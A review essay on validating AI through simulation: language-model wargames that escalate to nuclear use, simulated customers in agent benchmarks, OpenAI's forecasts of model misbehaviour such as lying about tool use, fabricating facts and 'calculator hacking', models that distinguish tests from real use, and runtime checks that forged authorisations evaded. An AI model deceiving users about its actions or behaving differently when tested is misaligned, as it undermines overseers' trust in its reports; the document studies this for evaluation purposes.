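Lastly, wargamers can validate single parts of a simulation, such as a missile's range. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on how US military simulations represent foreign forces, but any agency would find it much harder to certify how readily a foreign president would use those forces. Wargamers can also check that a model follows the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares language models with people and with game theory in a simulated race to develop AI, and it applies such a check before interpreting any model's moves as strategy.

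### Models and experts in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) offers the most careful comparison with human players. The study divided 214 people with national-security backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which a US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels.

In the first move, the teams decided when US forces could fire and how they could use a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In the second move, the teams planned what to do next. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China then tried to escalate. They ran 80 simulated games for each set-up of three OpenAI models, and in each game one model wrote the whole team's discussion.

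Over the two moves, teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose 16 of these actions, GPT-4 matched 10 and GPT-4o matched 9. A match means only that the difference was not statistically significant, which is weak evidence of agreement in a study of this size. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the test would miss a gap of 18 percentage points about half the time for an action that half the teams choose.

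The models did better at reproducing the effects of changes to the scenario. China's behaviour affected the choices of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on any of them. But each comparison had only about 24 human teams per side, so the researchers could reliably detect a change's effect on the humans only if it shifted an action's frequency by around 40 percentage points or more.

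Other results suggest that the simulated teams reached their decisions differently from human teams. Their discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", with little real exchange between players. Describing every player as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did. Adding three priorities to the president's briefing, including avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 choose to fire at Chinese vessels more often.

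All three models are old, so these figures don't describe current ones. The study looked at where the models differed from a particular group of experts, most of whom had a US perspective, so it could not show whether the experts or the models were closer to what a real president's advisers would do.

### A Russia that was too reasonable

A more recent game relied on expert judgement. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers play against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The game's five turns covered about 24 hours.

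The organisers gave ChatGPT a list of Russian priorities and institutions with numerical weights, and a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the simulated Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage to make Norway look like the aggressor.

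The attachés and outside Russia specialists recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability from real Russian behaviour. The mixture also divided the NATO side over whether to continue or hold back, which is useful in an exercise. But they found the simulated Russia too rational, because it never made a nuclear threat, never used personal contact between heads of state to apply pressure, and never reacted out of proportion. They also complained that it rarely explained why it chose one action over another.

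Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and suggests adding "calibrated unpredictability", such as a greater appetite for risk after a humiliation. This might make the game more realistic, but the designers would have to decide how much unpredictability to add. No data exist on how a Russian president reacts to NATO inspecting a platform off Svalbard, so they would be writing part of the answer into the prompt.

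### Where does escalation come from?

Most research on language-model wargames has raised the opposite concern, that the models are too aggressive. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started this discussion. In the study, five models played countries and chose from a list of actions. Most of them escalated even in scenarios that began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of its answers. These results don't show that the models would advise a real government to escalate without provocation.

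Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. Three models played the leaders of two nuclear powers across 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both players chose at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

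Each model played six games against each rival and both sides of one game against itself, for a total of 14 sides. The table shows Payne's percentages converted to counts.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
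| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

The difference between 12 and 9 out of 14 could easily be due to chance. The accident rule also caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars by raising an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effects. No model chose one of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing. The rules may be partly responsible, since every game had a winner and conceding brought a player closer to losing.

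Payne says such simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. No people played this game, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been under the same rules.

League and Dawson expected similar results when they simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

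They suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game gives its players, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out other explanations. For example, if none of a version's three runs ended in nuclear war, the true rate could still be as high as 63%. Their games also differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves. Red could still write its own moves in the third version, so free choice was not enough to prevent nuclear use once Red had a goal.

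Panda and Reddie blame the training data. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to back down or tolerate defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Lamparth and colleagues cite research by Emery (2021) on much earlier US military attempts to replace human players with computer models, which weren't trained on strategists' writing. Those games also had more "rational" play and more nuclear use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes Emery's hypothesis that very abstract games encourage escalation because they hide its human and ethical consequences.

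The evidence conflicts on whether training on human feedback also contributes to escalation. Payne suggests that it may, but in the study by Rivera and colleagues, the only model without this training showed the worst escalation.

The game's design matters a great deal. Russia never made a nuclear threat when escalation was penalized, and there was nuclear war under an order to win. A goal in the prompt doesn't in itself make the escalation unrealistic, because real governments have goals too. But they have many, including survival and staying in office, and a prompt with one objective leaves most of them out. Strategists can't treat the share of games that end in nuclear use as the probability of nuclear war, because changing one sentence in the prompt might change that share greatly.

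League and Dawson propose an experiment that would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary only whether players choose from a list and whether they have a set goal. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. Their estimate is consistent with the sample size needed to reliably detect a rise in nuclear use from 20% to 40%, which is about 80 games for each of the four combinations, or 320 in total.

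### Five failure modes

In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin names five ways in which these games can mislead the people who use them.

"Decision laundering" means presenting a preference as the finding of an independent analysis. Suppose a headquarters already wants to move missiles closer to a border. It adjusts the prompts until the plan works, then reports that the plan succeeded in 900 of 1,000 games. Organisers can also do this with human players, as the scripting of Millennium Challenge 2002 showed, but with a language model it takes only an afternoon and there are no human players to object.

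Adjudication opacity means that nobody can tell why the adjudicator ruled as it did. If a model rules that a blockade collapses after ten days, planners need to know whether this follows from fuel stocks or just makes a good story. Asking the model may not reveal the reason. In the Arctic game, ChatGPT had to give a rationale each turn, but it tended to describe what the move achieved instead of why it had chosen that move.

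In role collapse, players who should be different all act alike, as the pacifists and sociopaths did in Lamparth and colleagues' study. In-Q-Tel had similar trouble with its AI assistants, some of which leaned towards negotiation even when this didn't fit their assigned personalities. A game between a cautious finance minister and a reckless general is of little use if both give the same advice.

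An adjudicator can also escalate a conflict when no player has chosen to, which Matlin calls escalation-through-adjudication. For example, Blue might send a frigate to follow a Red ship, and the adjudicator might write that the two collide and 40 sailors drown. Red then retaliates, and the report cites the game as evidence that Red is aggressive. Payne's accident rule had a similar effect on GPT-5.2's games, but Payne had written the rule and could identify every accident. A language model might habitually add disasters without anyone noticing the pattern.

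The last is a failure of strategic imagination, in which the game leaves out moves that would surprise the planners. In Millennium Challenge, the Red commander launched attacks from commercial ships. A model that favours the most likely next move may never produce a move like that, and the planners could mistake the lack of surprises for evidence that their plan has no weaknesses.

Matlin concludes that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear operators, for example, write them for their regulator. "Auditable" means that outsiders can check the argument and the evidence. According to Matlin, neither ordinary benchmarks nor the wargames themselves can establish safety here.

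How hard it would be to validate a wargame played by language models depends on what its users claim it can do. A team could probably make a case for a game that only suggests enemy moves for staff officers to consider, if people make the rulings and keep a record of every run. It is hard to imagine a convincing case for a game that estimates how likely an adversary is to use nuclear weapons, because the most important evidence doesn't exist.

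### Are human wargames any better?

League and Dawson argue that we should compare AI players with human players, not perfection. Human wargames influence policy without a safety case, and it would be hard to make one for many of them. Proud Prophet may have improved US nuclear policy, but it was a single game. League and Dawson say that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they have reviewed didn't measure statistical significance adequately or run enough baselines for comparison. Players' backgrounds and moods also vary, and being in a game strongly biases them towards doing something.

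This is a fair point against anyone who accepts human games uncritically. But human players are the same species as the leaders whose decisions the game is about, and they can answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Cohen adds that people bring grudges, preferences and poor memories to a game, as they do to a war. She doubts that a language model will ever be able to conduct the kind of game she specialises in the way a professional does. That may be too strong, since a designer could write a grudge into a prompt. But the simulated sociopaths behaved like pacifists, which suggests it would be wise to check whether such a prompt works.

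Being stricter with machine games also makes practical sense, because a chart of 10,000 simulated wars looks like solid statistics, while a single game with 12 officers is obviously a small sample.

### Do more runs help?

Extra runs don't remove a systematic error, which League and Dawson compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale. For a simulated crisis, the typical error in the estimated rate of escalation is:

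typical error = √(b² + q(1 − q)/n)

Here n is the number of games, q is the rate at which the simulated players escalate, and b is the difference between q and the true rate. Running more games reduces only the second term.

Suppose real governments would escalate in 20% of such crises and simulated governments escalate in 50%. An estimate of the real rate from ten simulated games would have a typical error of 34 percentage points. With 1,000 games the error would be 30 points, and adding more games would never bring it below that. Five games with human players who escalate at the true rate would give a typical error of 18 points. If the human players escalated 35% of the time instead, the error would be 26 points, which is still lower than with 1,000 simulated games.

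With a much smaller bias, the simulation would be more accurate. If simulated governments escalated in 25% of games, 1,000 games would have a typical error of about 5 points. But nobody can measure the bias b for a war that hasn't happened, so nobody can know which case applies.

Using several models reveals some of the bias. If two models give conflicting answers about a crisis, at least one must be wrong. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a bias from being trained on the same books on deterrence.

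Running a game more times is more useful for two other purposes. One is comparing versions of a game, as in League and Dawson's proposed experiment. If the simulated players are too aggressive by the same amount in both versions, the error cancels out. But the error may differ between versions, and then the comparison shows only how the model plays.

Planners can also use these wargames to search for dangerous possibilities. If a chain of events happens in 1% of games, ten games have about a 10% chance of including it, while 300 games have about a 95% chance. Planners can read the log, check whether each step is physically and politically possible, and change the plan if every step is, without knowing how likely the chain is in reality. The search will miss any possibility the model never generates.

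### What defence organisations use them for

In public statements, defence and intelligence organisations mostly describe modest uses. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project between In-Q-Tel and the CIA's digital directorate, though it gives its writers' own views, not official ones. Snow Globe, In-Q-Tel's wargaming platform, can play advisers, allies or adversaries, write scenarios and judge results. It can also run games without people "to anticipate possible outcomes".

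The joint project instead uses it to find out how intelligence officers work with AI assistants. In a game in April 2025, six people developed a response to a crisis between fictional countries. They chose assistants with personalities such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" and "Tactician". Three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested an option they hadn't considered. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", which measures believability.

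Brennan and colleagues also see a language model's tendency to make things up as an advantage in a wargame, because an adjudicator has to invent events that fit the story. This makes sense for an exercise about teamwork, but in a game that tests whether a war plan would work, planners would need to guard against invented events.

The US Army War College has used language models for teaching. War Room (2026), its online journal, reports that a few seminars tried a simpler tabletop exercise in which language models sped up adjudication, after earlier games with strict rules produced mixed results. A wrong ruling does less harm in a seminar, since an instructor can correct it and the students may learn from arguing about it.

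Military organisations have begun using language models in open-ended wargames to gain insight into the consequences of real-world decisions, according to *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 unclassified studies. Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military and wants more of this work, says that AI-enabled games are still a very small part of wargaming and that there is too little comparative evidence to guide doctrine or procurement.

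Matlin recommends using open-ended wargames to stress-test the AI agents that might one day advise commanders. The lack of a referent is less of a problem here, because the agent in the game can be the same one that would give the advice. League and Dawson also favour this use because they expect people and AI to make future decisions together. Panda and Reddie agree that games between language models provide data about the models, but think such games offer little insight into how people would fight a nuclear war. A defence ministry considering an AI adviser could learn a lot from seeing it recommend a nuclear strike in a game. If the adviser recommends restraint in every game, the ministry still has to ask whether it would do the same in a real crisis.

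## Does an AI agent behave the same with simulated users and tools?

Developers of ordinary AI agents (language models that act through software tools) can compare an agent's behaviour in a simulation with its behaviour with real customers, which a defence ministry with an AI adviser cannot do.

Developers do most of their testing of AI agents in simulation. Tests with real people are slow and expensive, and developers would have to repeat them for every new version. Some tests would be dangerous, such as giving an agent access to a company's only copy of its files to see whether it deletes the wrong ones. So developers have another language model play the customer or colleague, and sometimes the software too. ToolEmu (2023) was an early example. When the agent tries to use a tool, a language model writes the response the tool would have given, so an agent can "send" a bank transfer without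 moving any money.

### The same tasks with people and with simulated customers

In τ-bench, a popular benchmark, the agent works for an airline or an online shop. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions such as which items to return. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the required information. Two 2026 studies replaced the simulated customer with real people and left everything else unchanged.

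*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how an agent running on GPT-5.2 performed with real and simulated customers. First, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding 77.8% of the time with the easiest one.

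The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give their full name, email address and order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. They were also more polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, it used polite language in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and was less likely to complain when something went wrong. Tests that use only such customers rarely expose the agent to vague or angry ones.

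Success rates were lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with human users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. A simulator that was too helpful in some ways and too confused in others could match the human success rate by accident, so a matching rate is weak evidence of realism.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study used 18 shopping tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed in all five. This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50%. With American participants the rate was 45.2%, which looks close.

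But an average can hide errors in opposite directions, as it can for a weapon simulator, so Seshadri and colleagues used a measure called expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ w × |human success rate − simulated success rate|

They add up the absolute gaps at each difficulty level, weighting each by the share of human attempts at that level. For the Americans, the result was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39% of people. On the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 31% of people. Part of this gap is probably an artefact. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so it would probably have succeeded in some new simulated runs of these tasks too.

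The gap also depended on who the customers were. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. A company that tested only with simulated customers would not have learned that its agent served one group worse.

It might also have fixed the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but 24% of those with people, where the usual cause was a mistake by the customer. Some of those mistakes may come from the study's design, because participants were following shopping instructions they had been given, and a person who really wants a refund is less likely to forget to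 ask for it.

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across four simulators. *GAUGE* (2026) found a larger relative difference, with an average score of 0.32 when one company's model played the customer and 0.21 when another's did. A developer who switches simulators between versions of an agent could easily mistake the simulator's effect for a change in the agent.

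### Does the best agent still come first?

An inflated success rate does little harm if the developer only wants to know which agent is better and the simulator inflates every agent's score equally. To test this, researchers rank several agents with simulated users and again with real ones. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's τ (no relation to the benchmark):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of agents that appear in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that appear in opposite orders. The score is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

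Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared how simulated and real users ranked nine agents that build things such as web apps and games. The best of six simulators, which came from the benchmark *SimulatorArena* (2025), put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did, for a score of 0.67. Another, based on Claude Sonnet 5, got 10 pairs wrong and scored 0.44. These scores may be too high, because the same language model labelled users' reactions for both rankings, and any bias it has could affect both.

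Claude Sonnet 5 was the more realistic simulator by the study's other measures, which compare simulated users' behaviour and goals with those of real people. So a more realistic simulator doesn't necessarily rank agents better. *SimEval-IR* (2026) found similar results for simulated users of search engines. Simulators whose users clicked through results more like real people tended to rank search systems more accurately, but a classifier-based measure of realism barely correlated with ranking accuracy in the pooled data (a correlation of 0.09).

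Agents of similar quality are harder to rank. *AutoSim* (2026) compared a simulator's ranking of twelve search systems with the official one from NIST, the US standards institute, and found a τ of 0.66. Among the six systems closest in quality, τ was 0.33 on one year's data and 0.87 on another's. A developer choosing between two good candidates is usually comparing agents of similar quality, so a simulator that is mainly useful for identifying bad ones is unlikely to help much.

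A simulator can also get the overall ranking right while being wrong about individuals, much as simulated survey respondents can. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then played each person, using a profile that included their values and how they wanted AI to behave. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order as the people did. But the average τ between a person's ranking and their simulated counterpart's was only 0.11, compared with 0.57 between the person's own ranking and their own ratings. The simulated user picked the person's favourite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A company could use this simulation to choose one chatbot for everyone, but not to choose the best one for each customer.

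Developers should avoid having a model judge itself. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models help people manage their emotions, used two simulators, and each gave a higher score to the model it was built on.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This is much cheaper than testing everything with people and would reveal an error big enough to change the decision.

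### Simulated users who accept broken work

Developers often score simulated users for realism before using them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested these scores by damaging a simulator in ten ways and checking whether the scores fell. For example, they told the simulator to favour one agent, accept broken work or pursue a different goal. Of four existing sets of measures, two each detected six of the ten faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' rankings.

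Undamaged simulators make similar mistakes. In one example, a user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files, while the other delivered only text prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had designed both the faults and the measures. Detecting a fault on average is also much easier than filtering out individual bad conversations. At a threshold that let through 5% of conversations with certain faults, their best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones, compared with 5% for a random filter.

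One fault made simulated users leave before they had checked the work, yet it made the simulator look better. The undamaged simulator wrote more messages than real users do, so the shorter conversations were closer to the human average length.

### Predicting misbehaviour before release

The system cards that AI companies publish with new models report how often the models fail safety tests. OpenAI's cards include a test called Challenging Prompts, made from real requests that earlier models handled badly. These requests are useful for finding weaknesses, but models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence, while OpenAI found violent content that broke its rules in about 0.014% of replies to real users.

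Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's attempt to predict how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same checks on real replies and compared the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

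This simulation uses messages from real users, which avoids the problem of simulated users being too helpful. But those users were talking to the previous model, and the simulation ends before they can react to the new one.

The table shows four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. The researchers improved the simulation after the release, but they finalized these forecasts before looking at the real rates.

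| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, an AI agent uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was too low by 33.5 per 100,000. Because that difference sounds small, Williams and colleagues mostly report the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller one, which is 21 here.

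The alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better on large changes, beating the assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across three releases, it also predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such changes in disallowed content, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. This is useful as an early warning, but nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change a lot, and therefore which forecasts to trust most.

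To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have matched the real rates. Most of the largest errors appeared in this test too, so they came from differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Some models can tell tests from real use, so the behaviour that developers measure may differ from the behaviour they get after release.

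Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outsider could still use forecasts this accurate to learn roughly which problems are common.

### Once in 100,000 conversations

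Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations, and its developer simulates 1,000. The chance of never seeing the behaviour is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.99

If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations can't give an estimate close to the true rate. In 99% of such tests, the developer never sees the behaviour and estimates a rate of zero. In almost all the others, it appears once, and the estimate is 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times too high.

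Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations. A developer who sees no occurrences in n conversations can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 conversations, that limit is 300 in 100,000, or 300 times the true rate. The developer would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once, and about 10 million to see the roughly 100 occurrences needed to estimate its rate with a typical error of 10%. If users have 100 million conversations with the model each week, the behaviour will happen about 1,000 times a week.

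OpenAI's much larger samples can also miss rare behaviours. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could be confident of finding only behaviours more common than about 2.9 in 100,000 replies. A behaviour that occurred once in 100,000 replies would appear about seven times and might go unnoticed.

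The model that checks the replies also has to be extremely accurate. If 10 in a million replies are harmful and the model wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms per million replies, and the estimated rate will be about 11 times the true rate.

Developers can reduce the number of conversations they need by testing more of the risky ones and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the dangerous behaviour happens only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of the total, and in one in 1,000 of those. Simulating 100,000 conversations about medicines would produce about 100 cases. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% gives the overall rate as precisely as 10 million random conversations would. But if the behaviour also happens in conversations about chemistry, which the developer didn't think to include, the estimate will be too low. And if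 a new model comes with a new tool, old conversations may contain nothing that would lead the model to misuse it.

### More realistic users and tools

Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't always work. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on what they had learned about real customers, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Training may work better. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), ratings from trained simulators correlated better with real people's ratings than ratings from simulators that had only a prompt.

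Another approach is to base each simulated user on a recorded one. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) does this with programmers who use coding agents. Replaying a programmer's old messages doesn't work, because a complaint about a mistake makes no sense if the new agent didn't make that mistake. So a language model infers from the recording what the programmer wanted, what they would accept and what led to each request. The simulated programmer then complains only if the new agent gives it a reason to.

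To test this, Kim and colleagues ran one agent with instructions to repeat the actions that had annoyed the real programmer, and another with instructions to avoid them. As in the metamorphic tests for generated code, nobody knows the exact correct output, here the programmer's replies, but the agent that avoids the mistakes should do better. It won 66% of the comparisons using their simulator and 51% to 56% using three others. A result of 50% would mean that the simulator did not distinguish between the agents. The test doesn't cover differences between real agents that no recorded programmer complained about.

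Simulated tools need checking as well, for the same reason as Boeing's flawed emulator of Starliner's service module. Williams and colleagues worked on this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. They couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might cause the very damage they were trying to predict. A language model played the tools instead, and they gave it four kinds of help:

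- the original conversation, including what the real tools had returned
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

They then showed another copy of the same model a real and a simulated continuation of each record and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

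This tests believability, and a judge based on the same model as the simulator may share its blind spots. In a more relevant comparison, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its past work with simulated tools, and it misbehaved about as often as it had with the real ones.

### Environments with a checkable state

A language model that simulates a booking system has only the text of the conversation so far as its record of bookings. If the agent cancels a flight, the simulated system might list the booking again twenty steps later. In an environment that stores its state explicitly, as τ-bench does in a database, a program deletes the booking and it stays deleted. A tester can then check the result with code.

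*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tracks the state of a simulated world to prevent an agent from breaking rules. In one simulation, an agent plans medical evacuations, and the program tracks the routes, the patients' records, and who has authorised what and when. Each time the agent proposes an action, the program tries it on a shadow copy of the simulated world and checks the result against written rules. It then either carries out the action or undoes it.

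This can catch violations that no single action reveals. The agent might request protected medical status for an aircraft, plan a route across the front line, add ammunition to the cargo list and then send the aircraft across. Each step can be lawful on its own, but a protected medical aircraft may not carry ammunition, so the program refuses the crossing. In the evacuation simulation, these checks stopped all nine scripted attacks, which had all succeeded without them, and didn't block any of the nine harmless sequences.

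The checks can catch only what the state and the rules cover. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could move records without passing the location check, and a forged authorisation also got through. The program recognised suspicious cargo from a fixed list of words, so an unusual description could evade it.

Customers may also care about something other than a correct final state. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. They judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those marked as successes. Customers can be wrong, for example if they don't notice that the agent booked the wrong date. But τ-bench can also mark a good solution as a failure because its designers expected a different one.

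Building an explicit state takes more work than having a language model simulate the tools, because developers have to program every object and rule, while a model can make up a response for almost any tool. Developers can combine the two. OpenAI's tool simulator runs commands in a real copy of the code where it can, and makes up a response only when the answer depends on something outside that copy.

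## Can generated video stand in for the road or the robot lab?

Robots and driverless cars need test environments too, and their mistakes can injure people. Engineers often test them in physics simulators, but someone has to model every object in the scene, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate well. A learned world model avoids most of this work. It is a neural network, trained on video, that takes recent camera images and an action and generates what the camera would record next. Engineers can connect a robot's controller (or "policy") to the world model and see how the controller performs without running a real robot.

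### One test, step by step

Google DeepMind has tested its Gemini Robotics controllers this way. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, took the company's video generator Veo 2 and trained it further on recordings of robots. A test has five steps:

1. The researchers take a starting image from each of the robot's four cameras and give the controller an instruction, such as to put the red grapes in the grey box.
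2. The controller plans about a second of arm movements.
3. Veo generates what the four cameras would show during those movements.
4. The controller receives the generated images and plans its next movements, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.
5. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

This is a closed-loop test, because the controller reacts to the results of its own actions. After the first step, though, Veo is building on images that it generated itself, so small errors accumulate. Suppose a world model draws a cup 1 mm further out of place at each step, and also enlarges any error already there by a tenth:

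new error = 1.1 × old error + 1 mm

After 8 steps the cup is about 11 mm out of place, which a gripper might tolerate, but after 30 steps the error is 164 mm. The controller will reach for the cup where the video shows it, so the test departs even further from what would have happened on a real table.

A world model of this kind also has no list of the objects on the table, whereas a simulated airline can keep its bookings in a database. If the robot's arm briefly hides a cup, the cup may reappear somewhere else or not at all. In one of the Veo videos, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling a different one. *ProWorld* (2026) compares several world models after about 20 seconds and shows objects disappearing and grasps in the wrong place. Its test tasks often take more than 30 seconds.

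### Comparisons with real robots

Choromanski and colleagues checked Veo's predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots, using eight versions of the controller and five tasks. Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and simulated success rates correlated strongly with real ones. But the simulated robots succeeded less often than the real robots.

The researchers also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then set up the same scenes on real tables. For the best controller, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would affect its success least and the unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86, although with so few conditions this could be partly luck.

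The researchers used the same method to look for dangerous behaviour. A simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the real robot made the same mistakes. This is a sensible use of a world model because it can reveal dangerous mistakes without putting anyone at risk. But confirming these dangers doesn't show how many others the Veo simulations missed.

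Other teams ran closed-loop comparisons in 2026. Robots did better in generated video than in reality in two studies from March, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* and *Persistent Robot World Models*. They did worse in generated video than in reality in *Mem-World*, which gives the world model a memory so that objects stay where they were. *ProWorld*, from October, is among the most recent of these comparisons.

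| Study | Real tests | Correlation with real results | Success in generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Over 1,600 trials | Strong; 0.86 across changed scenes for one controller | Too low |
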